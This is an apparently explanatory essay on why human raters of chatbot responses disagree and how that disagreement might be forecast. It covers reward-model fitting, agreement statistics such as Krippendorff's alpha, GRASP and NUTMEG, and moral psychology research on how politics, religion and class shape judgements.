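# Predicting where human raters will systematically disagree about AI responses

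## What raters disagree about, and why prediction would help

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people called raters, also known in research papers as annotators or labelers, to judge the chatbots' answers, and use those judgements to change how the chatbots behave. A preference dataset contains prompts, AI responses and people's choices between those responses. Raters shown the same prompt and responses often disagree. Sometimes one of them has made a mistake. At other times they want different things from the answer, and what they want may vary with their politics, age or culture. If research on human values could predict which requests will divide people because they want different things, developers would know where a single rater's judgement is least safe to rely on.

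### How ratings train a model

In the most common task, a rater sees one prompt and two responses and chooses the better response. In many versions, the rater also says how much better it is. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that allows no tie, though developers usually reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. Raters may also rank several responses, score one response from 1 to 5, or click a thumbs-up while using a product. When the question is about harm, raters often judge one response by itself. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's raters marked whether each response contained violent content, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

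The same project shows how such judgements become training. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The usual method fits those numbers so that the gap between two scores matches the chance that a rater prefers one response to the other:

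P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 70 out of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting score gap is about 0.85. If 51 prefer it, the gap is about 0.04. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers take a majority vote before this fitting. The vote records a 70–30 split and a 51–49 split as the same win for A. The training data then doesn't distinguish a near-tie from unanimity, and nobody can recover which raters were in the minority.

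### One request, two careful raters

Whether that loss matters depends on what the raters were disagreeing about. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank responses to value-sensitive prompts and to rate or write criteria for a good answer. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child "about our beliefs on being gay" but doesn't say what those beliefs are. Suppose the parent adds that they are religious and that the family's faith disapproves of same-sex relationships.

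Two OpenAI models gave quite different answers to the original prompt. GPT-5-Chat offered general advice about honesty, age and kindness, and left a blank for the family's belief. GPT-5-Thinking opened with unconditional love, supplied wording for three age groups, and gave parents of teenagers a choice between an affirming script and a traditional religious one. Hitzig and colleagues distilled criteria for this prompt from the crowd and selected them to be compatible with each other. The criteria included a neutral tone and an affirmation that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. These two are not obviously compatible for the religious parent, since a response can hardly stay neutral on a moral question and also affirm one answer to it.

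Two raters can both read every word and still disagree. One thinks the parent asked for help passing on a teaching, and that a good response gives this help gently without correcting the parent's faith. She prefers a response built around the traditional script. The other thinks first of the child, who may be gay, and prefers a response that tells the parent to affirm same-sex relationships. Both have followed the instruction to choose the more helpful response, and a supervisor could not point to a mistake by either of them.

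Suppose 100 raters compare an affirming script, a traditional script and a template that leaves the belief blank. Fifty-five rank the affirming script first, the template second and the traditional script last. The other 45 rank the template first, the traditional script second and the affirming script last. The affirming script beats each alternative 55–45, and training on the majority vote treats it as everyone's preference, even though 45 raters ranked it last.

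Keeping every individual choice makes the template the winner instead. It beats the affirming script 45% of the time and the traditional script every time, for an average of 72.5%, while the affirming script averages 55%. With enough data and no restriction on the scores, a standard reward model ranks responses by this average, which voting theorists call the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved this for raters who differ in ways the data do not record. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule tends to favour answers that few people mind over answers that divide them. A bland template may well be the right response to this parent, but the developer has then settled a dispute about religion and child-rearing by choosing a fitting procedure, probably without noticing.

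### Three sources of disagreement

Most requests are more ordinary than this one. When someone asks for a lentil soup recipe, raters may have to choose between a six-line version and a two-page version with notes on soaking and substitutions, and they disagree here too. Some people consistently prefer short recipes, but there is no obvious reason to expect churchgoers and atheists to disagree about the soaking notes.

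Careless reading can produce a split on either request. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 papers and interviewed ten researchers with experience of rating projects. The interviewees mostly described good-faith errors, caused by fatigue or by judging from keywords instead of reading the text. A tired rater might mark down the first response to the parent that mentions religion, without noticing what it says about religion. The same rater might make the opposite choice when rested the next morning.

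These cases have different sources:

- **Unstable judgement** produces random disagreement. Run the ratings again and the split falls differently.
- **Stable personal taste** produces a split that returns on repetition, although a rater's age, party or country gives no clue to which side he or she will take.
- **Differences shared by a group** produce a split that returns and that a measured trait helps to predict. This is group-linked disagreement.

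Structured disagreement covers both personal taste and group differences, because both rest on something stable in the rater. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) make nearly the same distinctions between individual identity, group identity and inconsistent behaviour. Rater leniency, a personal tendency to score everything higher or lower than other people do, needs separate handling because it affects scores but not choices between two responses. Two raters can give the same response a 3 and a 4 while agreeing entirely about which responses are better.

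In practice, a single disagreement can come from all three sources, and some disagreement comes from the task rather than the rater. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater would be consistent from one month to the next, so their disagreement would look like a difference in taste or values, even though a clearer instruction might have removed it. This could explain part of the disagreement over the parent's request.

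Can we use research from outside AI to predict which source of disagreement will dominate, given only the request type? A request type is a class of prompts that share a subject or task, such as political questions, medical advice or creative writing. Moral psychologists, political psychologists and researchers who run cross-cultural surveys have long studied what divides people. If their findings apply to raters, the parent's request should split them by religion or country, and the soup recipe should not. This prediction would be wrong if raters' traits explained no more of the split over the parent's request than of the split over the soup recipe, or if raters divided along a trait that nobody had named.

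Counting disagreements will not answer this, because different kinds of disagreement can occur at the same rate. Imagine that 100 raters, half of them secular and half religious, split 60–40 over the soup recipe, the parent's request and two summaries of a long contract that most of them skimmed. A month later they choose again, and each split is still 60–40. The 60 who choose the short recipe are the same people as before. So are the 60 who choose the affirming script for the parent, and they include 90% of the secular raters and 30% of the religious ones. The 60 who choose the first summary are largely different people from the first time.

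Disagreement rates can mislead in real data too. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowdworkers label items that earlier raters had found contentious. Pairs of workers agreed 68% of the time on whether a text was offensive, but only 59% of the time on whether one sentence follows from another, which looks like a matter of logic. Judged by disagreement alone, inference would seem to divide people more deeply than offensive language does.

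Abercrombie and colleagues suggest looking at both how much raters agree with each other and how consistent each rater is over time. If raters disagree with each other but stick to their own answers, they probably have different perspectives. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or the raters did poor work. The reasoning is sensible, but the paper's own test did not support it. Experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, and their labels did not correspond to the two measures. The sample was small, and the experts often disagreed with each other.

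### Error to remove or information to keep

Researchers have argued for years about how to handle disagreement between raters. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes two camps. Researchers who follow the longstanding practice collect several labels, average them or take the majority, and treat the remaining differences as a sign of poor work. Perspectivists treat the differences as information about the raters and the task.

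The older practice has decent reasons behind it. Crowdsourced work attracts spam, and agreement is an easy check. Conflicting preferences can also interfere with training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, found in early experiments that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led the models to pick up spurious cues such as text format, so it took steps to avoid such conflicts. The practice becomes a problem when people don't know what they are removing. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of machine-learning practitioners who could not tell minority opinions from noise, and Harvey and colleagues cite another in which managers read low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of raters.

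On the other side, *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) gave perspectivists the term "human label variation" for what they want to keep, which is variation that arises because a judgement is subjective or more than one answer is plausible. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue that preserving this variation is an end in itself, whether or not it improves a model, though they still want to prevent misclicks and misread instructions. OpenAI's CoVal dataset has a version for each camp. One keeps criteria that contradict each other, and the other prunes them to at most four compatible ones per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the pruned version often reflects the dominant views in the pool.

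Ghafouri and colleagues think that both camps have failed to ask whether a rating expresses a preference at all. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that on several political issues people's answers correlated only weakly with the answers they gave later. Many respondents apparently had no settled opinion and made one up because they were asked. Ghafouri and colleagues expect absent or improvised opinions to be a particular problem on abstract, value-laden and unfamiliar questions. A forecast that expects group-linked disagreement on value-laden requests and random disagreement on everyday ones would therefore miss a good deal of random disagreement on the value-laden requests.

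The dispute is therefore partly empirical. Nobody defends keeping misclicks, and few would defend deleting a religious minority's considered view, but the camps make different assumptions when they cannot tell whether a rating is an error or a real opinion. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) offers a statistical model that uses information about raters' backgrounds to remove noisy ratings while preserving systematic differences between groups. However, the model requires data on the relevant backgrounds, and it could presumably still treat a stable taste as noise if that taste doesn't align with the recorded groups.

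Observing disagreement also requires several people to rate the same item, which often doesn't happen. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but because of cost, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, so no disagreement could appear on them. Lambert estimates that one human preference in 2026 costs about $1, and sometimes more than $10, while a judgement by an AI model costs less than a cent. He finds that AI judgements have not fully replaced human ones. At $1 each, moving from one human rating to ten on 100,000 comparisons adds $900,000.

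A forecast based on the request type would allow targeted oversight. A developer could buy extra ratings and record raters' traits only where group-linked disagreement is likely, instead of wasting money on the soup request. The forecast would also help the developer choose a remedy, because different kinds of disagreement need different ones. Extra ratings average out random disagreement, and a setting for answer length resolves much of the disagreement that comes from personal taste. On the parent's request, a thousand more ratings would measure the split very precisely, but someone would still have to decide what the chatbot should say.

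## How statistics separate structured disagreement from noise

Suppose 50 secular and 50 religious raters approve or reject three AI responses, and each response gets 50 approvals. On response A, 25 raters in each group approve, but they all answer more or less at random. On response B, 40 secular raters approve (80%) but only 10 religious raters do (20%). On response C, 25 raters in each group approve, as on A, but everyone has a settled opinion.

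If an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the average on all three items is 0.5. Every rating is 0.5 away from that average, so the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.25 on each item. On item B, the group averages are 0.8 and 0.2, each 0.3 from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.3² = 0.09, or 36% of the total. The remaining 0.16 is variance between people in the same group.

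The gap also affects how often two randomly chosen raters agree. Two secular raters agree about item B if both approve (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both reject (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so the probability that they agree is 0.68. For one secular and one religious rater, it is 0.32.

| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, secular / religious | 50% / 50% | 80% / 20% | 50% / 50% |
| Share of variance between groups | 0% | 36% | 0% |
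| Chance that two raters in the same group agree | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Chance that two raters in different groups agree | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Raters who give the same answer a month later | 50% | 68% to 100% | 100% |

Only the last row distinguishes item A from item C, and filling it in requires asking the same raters again. The variance is all structured for item C and all noise for item A.

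Repeat ratings matter for item B too. The ten secular raters who rejected it may really dislike it, or every secular rater may have an 80% chance of approving it on any given day, in which case only 68% of them would give the same answer twice. The structured share of item B's variance is therefore between 36% and 100%, and one round of ratings gives only the lower figure. Most real items presumably fall between these extremes, since the crowdworkers whom Abercrombie and colleagues asked again after two weeks changed about a quarter of their answers.

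### Agreement corrected for chance

Researchers usually measure agreement before they fit any model. Raw percentages are misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If raters mark 95% of responses as safe and scatter their few "unsafe" marks at random, any two of them will agree 90.5% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is a standard correction for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

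Observed disagreement is the share of pairs of ratings of the same item that differ. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ among pairs drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of item. For numerical scales, the formula uses squared distances, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 3 and 4. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, and it can also be negative.

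Alpha's correction for chance agreement is large when one answer dominates. If two raters agree on 92% of responses and each marks 95% of them safe, alpha is only 0.16. If they agree equally often but each marks half the responses safe, alpha is 0.84. Comparing alpha between request types is therefore risky, because some get far more harmful responses than others.

Many fields treat 0.6 as the minimum for usable data. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, call such fixed thresholds unreasonable for crowdsourced work on subjective topics. They report typical values of 0.2 to 0.4 for judgements of toxicity and 0.3 to 0.5 for user preferences. A low value may reflect vague instructions, rare categories, cultural differences or careless raters, and the number alone doesn't show which. Alpha would be about 0 for a dataset made up only of items like A, and also for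 one made up only of items like B or only of items like C.

### Agreement inside and across groups

Calculating agreement separately for pairs within a group and pairs that straddle two groups does pick out item B. This is the idea behind the framework that Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *GRASP*. For agreement inside a group, they mainly use alpha. For agreement across groups they use a measure from Wong and colleagues, who developed it to compare ratings of the same facial expressions collected in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. It works like alpha, except that every pair contains one rater from each group. Dividing one figure by the other gives the Group Association Index:

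Group Association Index = in-group agreement / cross-group agreement

A value near 1 means group membership makes little difference. A value above 1 means members agree with each other more than with outsiders. A value below 1 means they agree more with outsiders, and the label probably groups people who have little in common on this task.

Suppose a dataset has 100 items. The two groups have the same approval rate on 80 of them, 90% for 40 items and 10% for the other 40. The remaining 20 are like item B, with secular raters favouring ten and religious raters favouring the other ten. Two raters from the same group then agree 79% of the time, and two from different groups agree 72% of the time. Corrected for chance, these figures become 0.58 and 0.44, which gives an index of 1.33.

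For the 20 divisive items alone, in-group agreement is 0.36 and cross-group agreement is −0.36, so the index is −1. A developer who searched for request types with values above 1 would miss the one with the sharpest division. The index can also mislead when agreement is very low. When Prabhakaran and colleagues applied it to offensiveness ratings of social media posts, it was 2.2 for raters over 50 in the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries). But in-group agreement was only 0.137 and cross-group agreement was 0.061, so these raters hardly agreed even with each other.

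Wong and colleagues have a version that handles negative values better. They divide cross-group agreement by the geometric mean of the two groups' in-group agreement. The result approximates the correlation between the groups' average ratings after removing random error. The 100 items score 0.75 on this measure, and the 20 divisive items score −1, which fits two groups with exactly opposite preferences.

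Gaps between groups can also arise by chance. If ten raters are split at random into two groups of five, on average 11% of the variance in their ratings will lie between the groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues check for this with a permutation test. Each rater keeps all their ratings but is randomly given another rater's profile of age, gender and race. The researchers then recalculate the agreement figures, and repeat the process many times. If the real figure is more extreme than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation for it.

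On item B, about two shuffles in a billion would produce a gap as large as the real one. If the groups had approved at 60% and 40%, about 7% of shuffles would match the gap, so even 100 raters would not be enough to distinguish a real difference from chance on a single item. Pooling many items helps, but ratings by the same person are not independent. One harsh rater who judges 350 conversations contributes 350 harsh judgements. The test accounts for this by shuffling whole profiles and keeping each person's ratings together.

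If a researcher tests 20 groups and none of them really differs, one will on average still pass the usual 5% threshold for significance. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore report which results remain significant after a correction for false discoveries. They also use the highest index among the groups on each axis, such as age or region, to decide which kinds of diversity to prioritise when recruiting raters. This probably favours axes with many small groups, because they have more chances to produce a high value.

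### A model with a term for each source

GRASP gives no estimate of how much disagreement comes from personal taste. A mixed model can provide one by treating each score as a sum:

score = overall average + item + rater leniency + group-by-item + rater-by-item + error

A religious rater's score of 3 out of 5 can combine several effects that cancel out. For example, the overall average might be 3.0. The response is better than most (+0.5), and the rater is generous with everything (+0.4), but religious raters particularly dislike this response (−0.8). The rater personally likes its brevity (+0.3) but was distracted while reading it (−0.4).

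The model is "mixed" because it combines ordinary averages with terms that it treats as random draws from a distribution. For those terms, the main result is a variance: how much raters differ in leniency, for example, or how much groups differ in their reactions to particular items. The item term captures what everyone agrees on, so it isn't disagreement at all. The group-by-item term is group-linked disagreement, and the rater-by-item term is the stable personal part. Both count as structured. With leniency set aside, the structured share is:

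(group-by-item variance + rater-by-item variance) / (group-by-item variance + rater-by-item variance + error variance)

Psychologists have long used models like this to study taste. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, people judged artworks and faces in two sessions, and the model had terms for the judge, the object, the session and each pair of these. The second session is essential because the model can't separate taste from error if each rater scores each item only once. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* also has terms for repeat exposure. Without such a term, a model would count it as inconsistency if everybody became a little harsher the second time.

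The division between group and personal disagreement depends on what the researchers recorded about the raters. If nobody had asked the 100 raters about religion, the 0.09 on item B would move into the rater-by-item term and look like personal taste. A large personal component can therefore be a sign of a group difference that the researchers didn't measure.

Forecasting also requires a change to the model, because a group's reaction to one item can't be used to predict its reaction to the next. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) describes each item by its features, such as the number of hateful words, and estimates how groups differ in their reactions to those features. Similarly, a model that forecasts disagreement from request types needs an interaction term between group and request type.

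### Why leniency affects scores but not choices

Suppose most raters score one response 2 for harmfulness and another 3, on a scale from 1 to 5, while a stricter rater scores them 3 and 4. If a developer counts any score of 3 or higher as harmful, most raters have flagged only the second response, but the strict rater has flagged both. The average harm score for a request type also depends partly on how many strict raters happened to work on it.

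Ask the same people which response is less harmful, and they all choose the first. The strict rater has added one point to each response, and the point disappears when one score is subtracted from the other:

(first response + strictness) − (second response + strictness) = first response − second response

Examiners found paired comparison useful long before AI developers did. *Paired Comparison Methods* (Bramley, 2007) describes how British exam boards had judges compare pairs of scripts to check whether different boards set the same standards. Only the scripts' relative merit counted, so it didn't matter how good a judge thought they were in absolute terms.

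The cancellation works only if the rater is equally strict about both responses. If someone is strict about sexual content but relaxed about violence, that difference will affect their choice between a sexual response and a violent one, and the statistical model should count it as rater-by-item disagreement. Strictness can also vary with the question. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimated this effect for language models that rated online comments, and found that the models were less severe than expected when asked simply whether a comment was hate speech.

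Choices also hide some real disagreement, since two raters may agree that the first response is better while one of them thinks a chatbot should give neither. It is often unclear whether leniency reflects a real standard or just a habit of using one end of the scale. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* calls the term for leniency ambiguous and leaves it out of its estimate of personal taste. I think analyses of harm ratings should also leave it out by default, although this could discard a group's considered view that chatbots should be more cautious in general.

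Ignoring leniency can make group differences look far more certain than they are. Maurer and colleagues reanalysed about 13,000 offensiveness ratings by 262 people. In a model with no leniency term, raters aged 25 to 29 scored comments 0.30 points lower than the reference age group, a highly significant difference. Adding a term for each rater's leniency left the estimate at 0.30 but more than tripled its standard error, and neither this effect nor any other demographic effect in the model remained significant. Each person had supplied about 50 ratings, which the first model treated almost as if they came from 50 different people. The groups may still differ in average severity, but 262 raters are too few to show it. Groups may also differ on particular kinds of comment, which would require a separate term to detect.

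### How NUTMEG removes noise

The methods so far measure disagreement in a dataset. NUTMEG, a model from Ivey and colleagues, is designed to identify which individual ratings to discard. It assumes that each group has one true label for each item, and that each rater has a competence score, the probability of giving their group's label. The rest of the time the rater is "spamming", which here includes honest mistakes as well as cheating, and answers according to a personal habit, such as usually clicking "safe".

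The model estimates the true labels and the competence scores together, because neither is known at the start. A rater who often matches other members of the same group gets a high competence score, and their answers then count more in estimating the group's labels. Older models of this type assume one true label for everybody, so a careful member of a minority can look incompetent. In simulations with known answers, NUTMEG's competence scores correlated at 0.81 with the true scores, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the older model it most resembles.

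On item B, NUTMEG would probably choose "approve" for secular raters and "reject" for religious ones. It would keep the division between the groups but treat the ten dissenters in each as noise, even if all of them would give the same answer next month. The problem is worse on item C, where the model would treat half of each group as wrong whichever label it chose. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that opinions within real groups vary more than the model assumes. Their simulations could not show how much this variation matters, because the simulated raters either gave their group's opinion or answered at random.

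The simulations also showed that NUTMEG overestimated disagreement between groups when there was very little of it and underestimated it when there was a great deal. This would make the difference in disagreement between a soup recipe and a religious question look smaller than it is. On real ratings, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than those trained on the alternatives, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness.

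### The data each method needs

All of these methods need several raters per item, but their other requirements differ.

| Method | Rater profiles | Repeated ratings | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | No | No | Enough items to estimate chance agreement |
| GRASP | Yes | No | Several raters from each group on the same items |
| Mixed model, group-by-item term | Yes | No | Many items per rater, to estimate leniency |
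| Mixed model, rater-by-item term separate from error | Only to split off group differences | Yes | Many items per rater |
| NUTMEG | Yes, or groups inferred from behaviour | No | Enough raters from the smallest group |

The smaller a group's share of the raters, the more ratings each item needs to capture that group's views. In the NUTMEG simulations, five ratings per item were enough for 92% accuracy on a minority's labels when it made up 30% of the raters, but a minority of 10% needed more than 15. Recruiting more people from the small group takes fewer ratings than adding raters at random. For example, one of the datasets used to test GRASP includes at least three ratings of every item from each of eight world regions.

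Repeated ratings from the same person are much rarer than rater profiles. Abercrombie and colleagues searched a library of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported how consistently raters agreed with themselves. Most of those appear to have repeated the items within a single session, when raters may remember their earlier answers. Most public datasets can therefore show whether disagreement follows a recorded trait, but not whether the rest is personal taste or noise.

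## What moral psychology predicts

To decide which traits to record, researchers need a theory of which differences between people matter. The best-known candidate is moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with colleagues. It holds that people everywhere can develop the same few moral concerns, and that upbringing and culture affect how much weight each person gives them. The original list had five: care for people who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Purity covers chastity, disgust, and the idea that some acts degrade a person even if nobody gets hurt.

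The theory became famous for its claim that liberals value virtues based on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five concerns. *When Morality Opposes Justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007) made this claim and argued that conservatives therefore have moral worries that liberals don't recognise as moral. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) found this difference between the two groups in four studies that used several kinds of measure. If raters differ in the same way, a conservative may see a moral problem in a response where a liberal sees only a matter of taste.

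### How closely the foundations follow politics and religion

Most of the evidence comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant considerations such as unequal treatment are to deciding whether something is right or wrong. In the second half, they rate how much they agree with statements like "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed."

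*Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021) pooled 89 samples and confirmed the basic difference between liberals and conservatives. However, the effects looked inflated among the 192,870 visitors to YourMorals.org, a research website and major source of data on the questionnaire. These visitors chose to take part, and their interest in politics explained some of the inflation. The effects also varied between countries, and between Black and White respondents.

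Two other studies can be used to compare politics with religion. *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* (Castilla-Estévez, 2026) pooled results from 96,851 people. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) tested a revised questionnaire on 3,902 people in 19 countries. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The revised version splits fairness into equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (people get what their efforts deserve).

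| Foundation | Correlation with right-wing or conservative identity (Castilla-Estévez) | Share of variance between Muslims, Christians and nonreligious people (Atari and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.15 | 8% |
| Fairness | −0.24 | 9% for equality, 7% for proportionality |
| Loyalty | 0.28 | 24% |
| Authority | 0.39 | 22% |
| Purity | 0.36 | 46% |

Politics explains about 15% of the variance in authority scores and 2% of the variance in care scores, based on the squared correlations. These correlations are averages over very different samples. If the true correlations are normally distributed around their average, the correlation for authority in a new sample could plausibly fall anywhere between about 0.08 and 0.63.

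Religion divides people far more over purity than over any other moral foundation. When Atari and colleagues considered all six foundations together, purity had the strongest link to religiosity and the weakest link to politics. Raters' religion is therefore probably a better predictor than their party of how they will react to sexual content. But the 46% is probably too high for raters in a single country. Around 84% of the Muslims in the sample lived in Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, so the comparison mixes religion with nationality.

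Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality also matters, because people on the left scored higher on equality and people on the right scored higher on proportionality. The two scores were only weakly correlated (0.21 on average). Requests about cheating in an exam and dividing a bonus both concern fairness, but only the bonus request sets equality against proportionality.

### When the same score means different things

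Comparing scores across countries assumes that people who care equally about purity will give similar answers wherever they live, which psychologists call measurement invariance. According to Atari and colleagues, Iurino and Saucier (2020) tested a short form of the original questionnaire in 27 countries and found that it lacked the invariance needed for such comparisons. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, which covers 30 societies, reaches a more favourable conclusion about the short form. The dispute may be partly about how strict the test of invariance should be. The questions can fall into the same five groups in every country even if a score of 4 reflects stronger concern in one country than in another.

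The revised questionnaire does better. Stoneman and Wright (2024), in *Moral foundations and political ideology in the UK*, confirmed its six-part structure in a random sample of the British population. Atari and colleagues also checked whether people with the same level of concern gave the same average answer to each question across their 19 countries. By a common rule of thumb, scores are comparable if no more than 25% of these averages differ. Five foundations passed, but for purity the figure was about 40%. The worst item described the human body as a temple with something sacred inside. Purity, which shows the largest differences between religious groups, therefore also has the least comparable scores.

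Some national differences seem to reflect how people use the rating scale. Japan had the lowest average on five of the six foundations, more likely because Japanese respondents avoid the top of the scale than because they care less about morality. PsyPost's *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives* describes a way to correct for this by subtracting each person's overall average from their score on each foundation. The same correction can be applied to national averages. Japan and Ireland have similar raw purity scores, 2.63 and 2.51, but purity is 0.10 points below the six-foundation average in Japan and 0.82 points below it in Ireland. Relative to their other concerns, Japanese respondents therefore gave purity more weight than Irish respondents did.

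Comparing raters within one country avoids some of these problems but not all. Earlier studies that Castilla-Estévez cites found that the original questionnaire also worked differently across racial and religious groups.

### Taboos without victims

Questionnaires ask people to describe their own morality, but an experiment that predates the theory asked them to judge particular acts. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) interviewed 180 adults and 180 children in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, wealthy Porto Alegre and poorer Recife. Half of each group had high socioeconomic status and half had low.

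The adults heard five stories designed to describe offensive acts that hurt no one. A woman cuts up her national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. A son breaks a deathbed promise to visit his mother's grave. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister secretly kiss on the mouth, and a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. For comparison, they also heard about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him. The interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the listener, whether somebody should stop or punish the person, and whether it would be all right in a country where it was the custom.

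| Adults who would stop or punish the person | Pushing a boy off a swing, low / high status | Five "harmless" stories, low / high status |
|---|---|---|
| Recife | 77% / 80% | 63% / 35% |
| Porto Alegre | 87% / 93% | 57% / 34% |
| Philadelphia | 100% / 100% | 63% / 19% |

Social class made little difference to judgements of plain physical harm but a large difference to judgements of taboo acts, which is the pattern a forecast for AI requests needs. The adults mentioned possible harm in 38% of their answers about the five stories, mostly to the person who performed the act, but the amount of harm they saw did not differ significantly by class or city. When Haidt and colleagues kept only the answers in which an adult found an act both harmless and bothersome, the class gap in Philadelphia grew to 78% versus 16%.

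When the interviewers asked instead whether the act would be acceptable in another country, class also divided people over the swing story, which involved plain harm. On average, 86% of low-status adults and 59% of high-status adults said that the act would still be wrong. The gap for the five stories was larger, at 43 points. Raters who agree that a chatbot should refuse a request may therefore still disagree about how wrong the request is.

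Class also mattered more than country, as Haidt later emphasised. A developer who recruits university graduates in ten countries could miss much of the disagreement that this study found within a single city. Class was confounded with race in Philadelphia, where the high-status adults were all White and the low-status adults were all Black. But everyone interviewed in Porto Alegre was White, and the class gap there was still 23 points.

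### Harm seen in different acts

In the main rival to moral foundations theory, Elliot Turiel and other developmental psychologists argued that morality everywhere concerns harm, rights and justice, and that people disagree about taboo acts because their cultures hold different beliefs about the consequences. In one of their examples, people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar considered it wrong for a widow to eat fish because they believed it would arouse her sexual appetite and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. To them the act had a victim, though an American might see only an arbitrary rule about food.

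Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein's theory of dyadic morality is a modern version of this view. They argue that people judge an act immoral to the extent that they perceive someone harming a vulnerable victim. On this account, religious and secular raters share a concern about harm but differ in whom they see as victims.

Haidt and colleagues compared the two explanations by checking whether being bothered by an act or seeing harm in it better matched a judgement that the act was wrong everywhere. Among the groups who mostly condemned the stories, being bothered matched this judgement 70% of the time and seeing harm 56%. Among the more permissive groups, mainly university students, seeing harm matched it 66% of the time and being bothered 55%. Each explanation fits one set of groups better, but neither fits very well, since random guessing on yes-or-no questions would match about half the time.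 Defenders of the harm account can reply that people may sense harm without being able to name a victim when an interviewer asks. That may be true, but it makes the account harder to test.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to cook the family dog after a car has killed it. One response gives a recipe with notes on food safety, and the other declines. Both theories are consistent with some raters preferring the refusal. If purity is the reason, they should still prefer it when the user adds that the meat is safe, that the family has no children and that everyone has agreed. If perceived harm is the reason, many of them should switch to the recipe once they read these details.

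The theories also differ about requests that involve suffering. Moral foundations theory treats care as a concern most people share, so it suggests fairly little group-linked disagreement about requests to hurt someone. The harm account suggests little disagreement only where people agree on who can be a victim. On that account, a request for instructions on snaring rabbits could divide raters as sharply as a sexual request, because some people think a rabbit's suffering matters a great deal and others do not. Both theories predict that raters will agree about a request for help poisoning a neighbour.

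### Abstract principles and concrete cases

Raters judge particular responses, which may weaken any forecast based on questionnaires. Blumenau and Lauderdale, in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, showed 3,973 people in Britain and the United States pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which act was worse. In one pair, a man lies about how many days he has taken off work, and another man punishes his dog by leaving it out in the rain. The experiment used 74 descriptions, each of an act that violated one of the five foundations.

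People on the left and right ranked the acts in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.94 in Britain and 0.91 in the United States. When another 2,321 Americans compared statements from the original questionnaire in the same way, the correlation was only 0.37. Politics made no difference to how people judged violations of purity, but it had some effect on how they judged violations of loyalty. Blumenau and Lauderdale conclude that liberals and conservatives describe their principles differently but react to concrete cases in much the same way.

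This is strong evidence against expecting large political splits over ordinary moral content, particularly because the task so closely resembles choosing between two AI responses. But it may not apply to every request. The 74 acts differ greatly in severity, so two groups can easily rank them similarly, whereas two responses to the same prompt may be much closer together. The descriptions also avoided political topics and particular social groups, which chatbot users bring up. Blumenau and Lauderdale repeated the comparison for voters of different parties and for people of different ages, genders, races, incomes and levels of education, but not for people of different religions, although religion is the trait most closely tied to purity.

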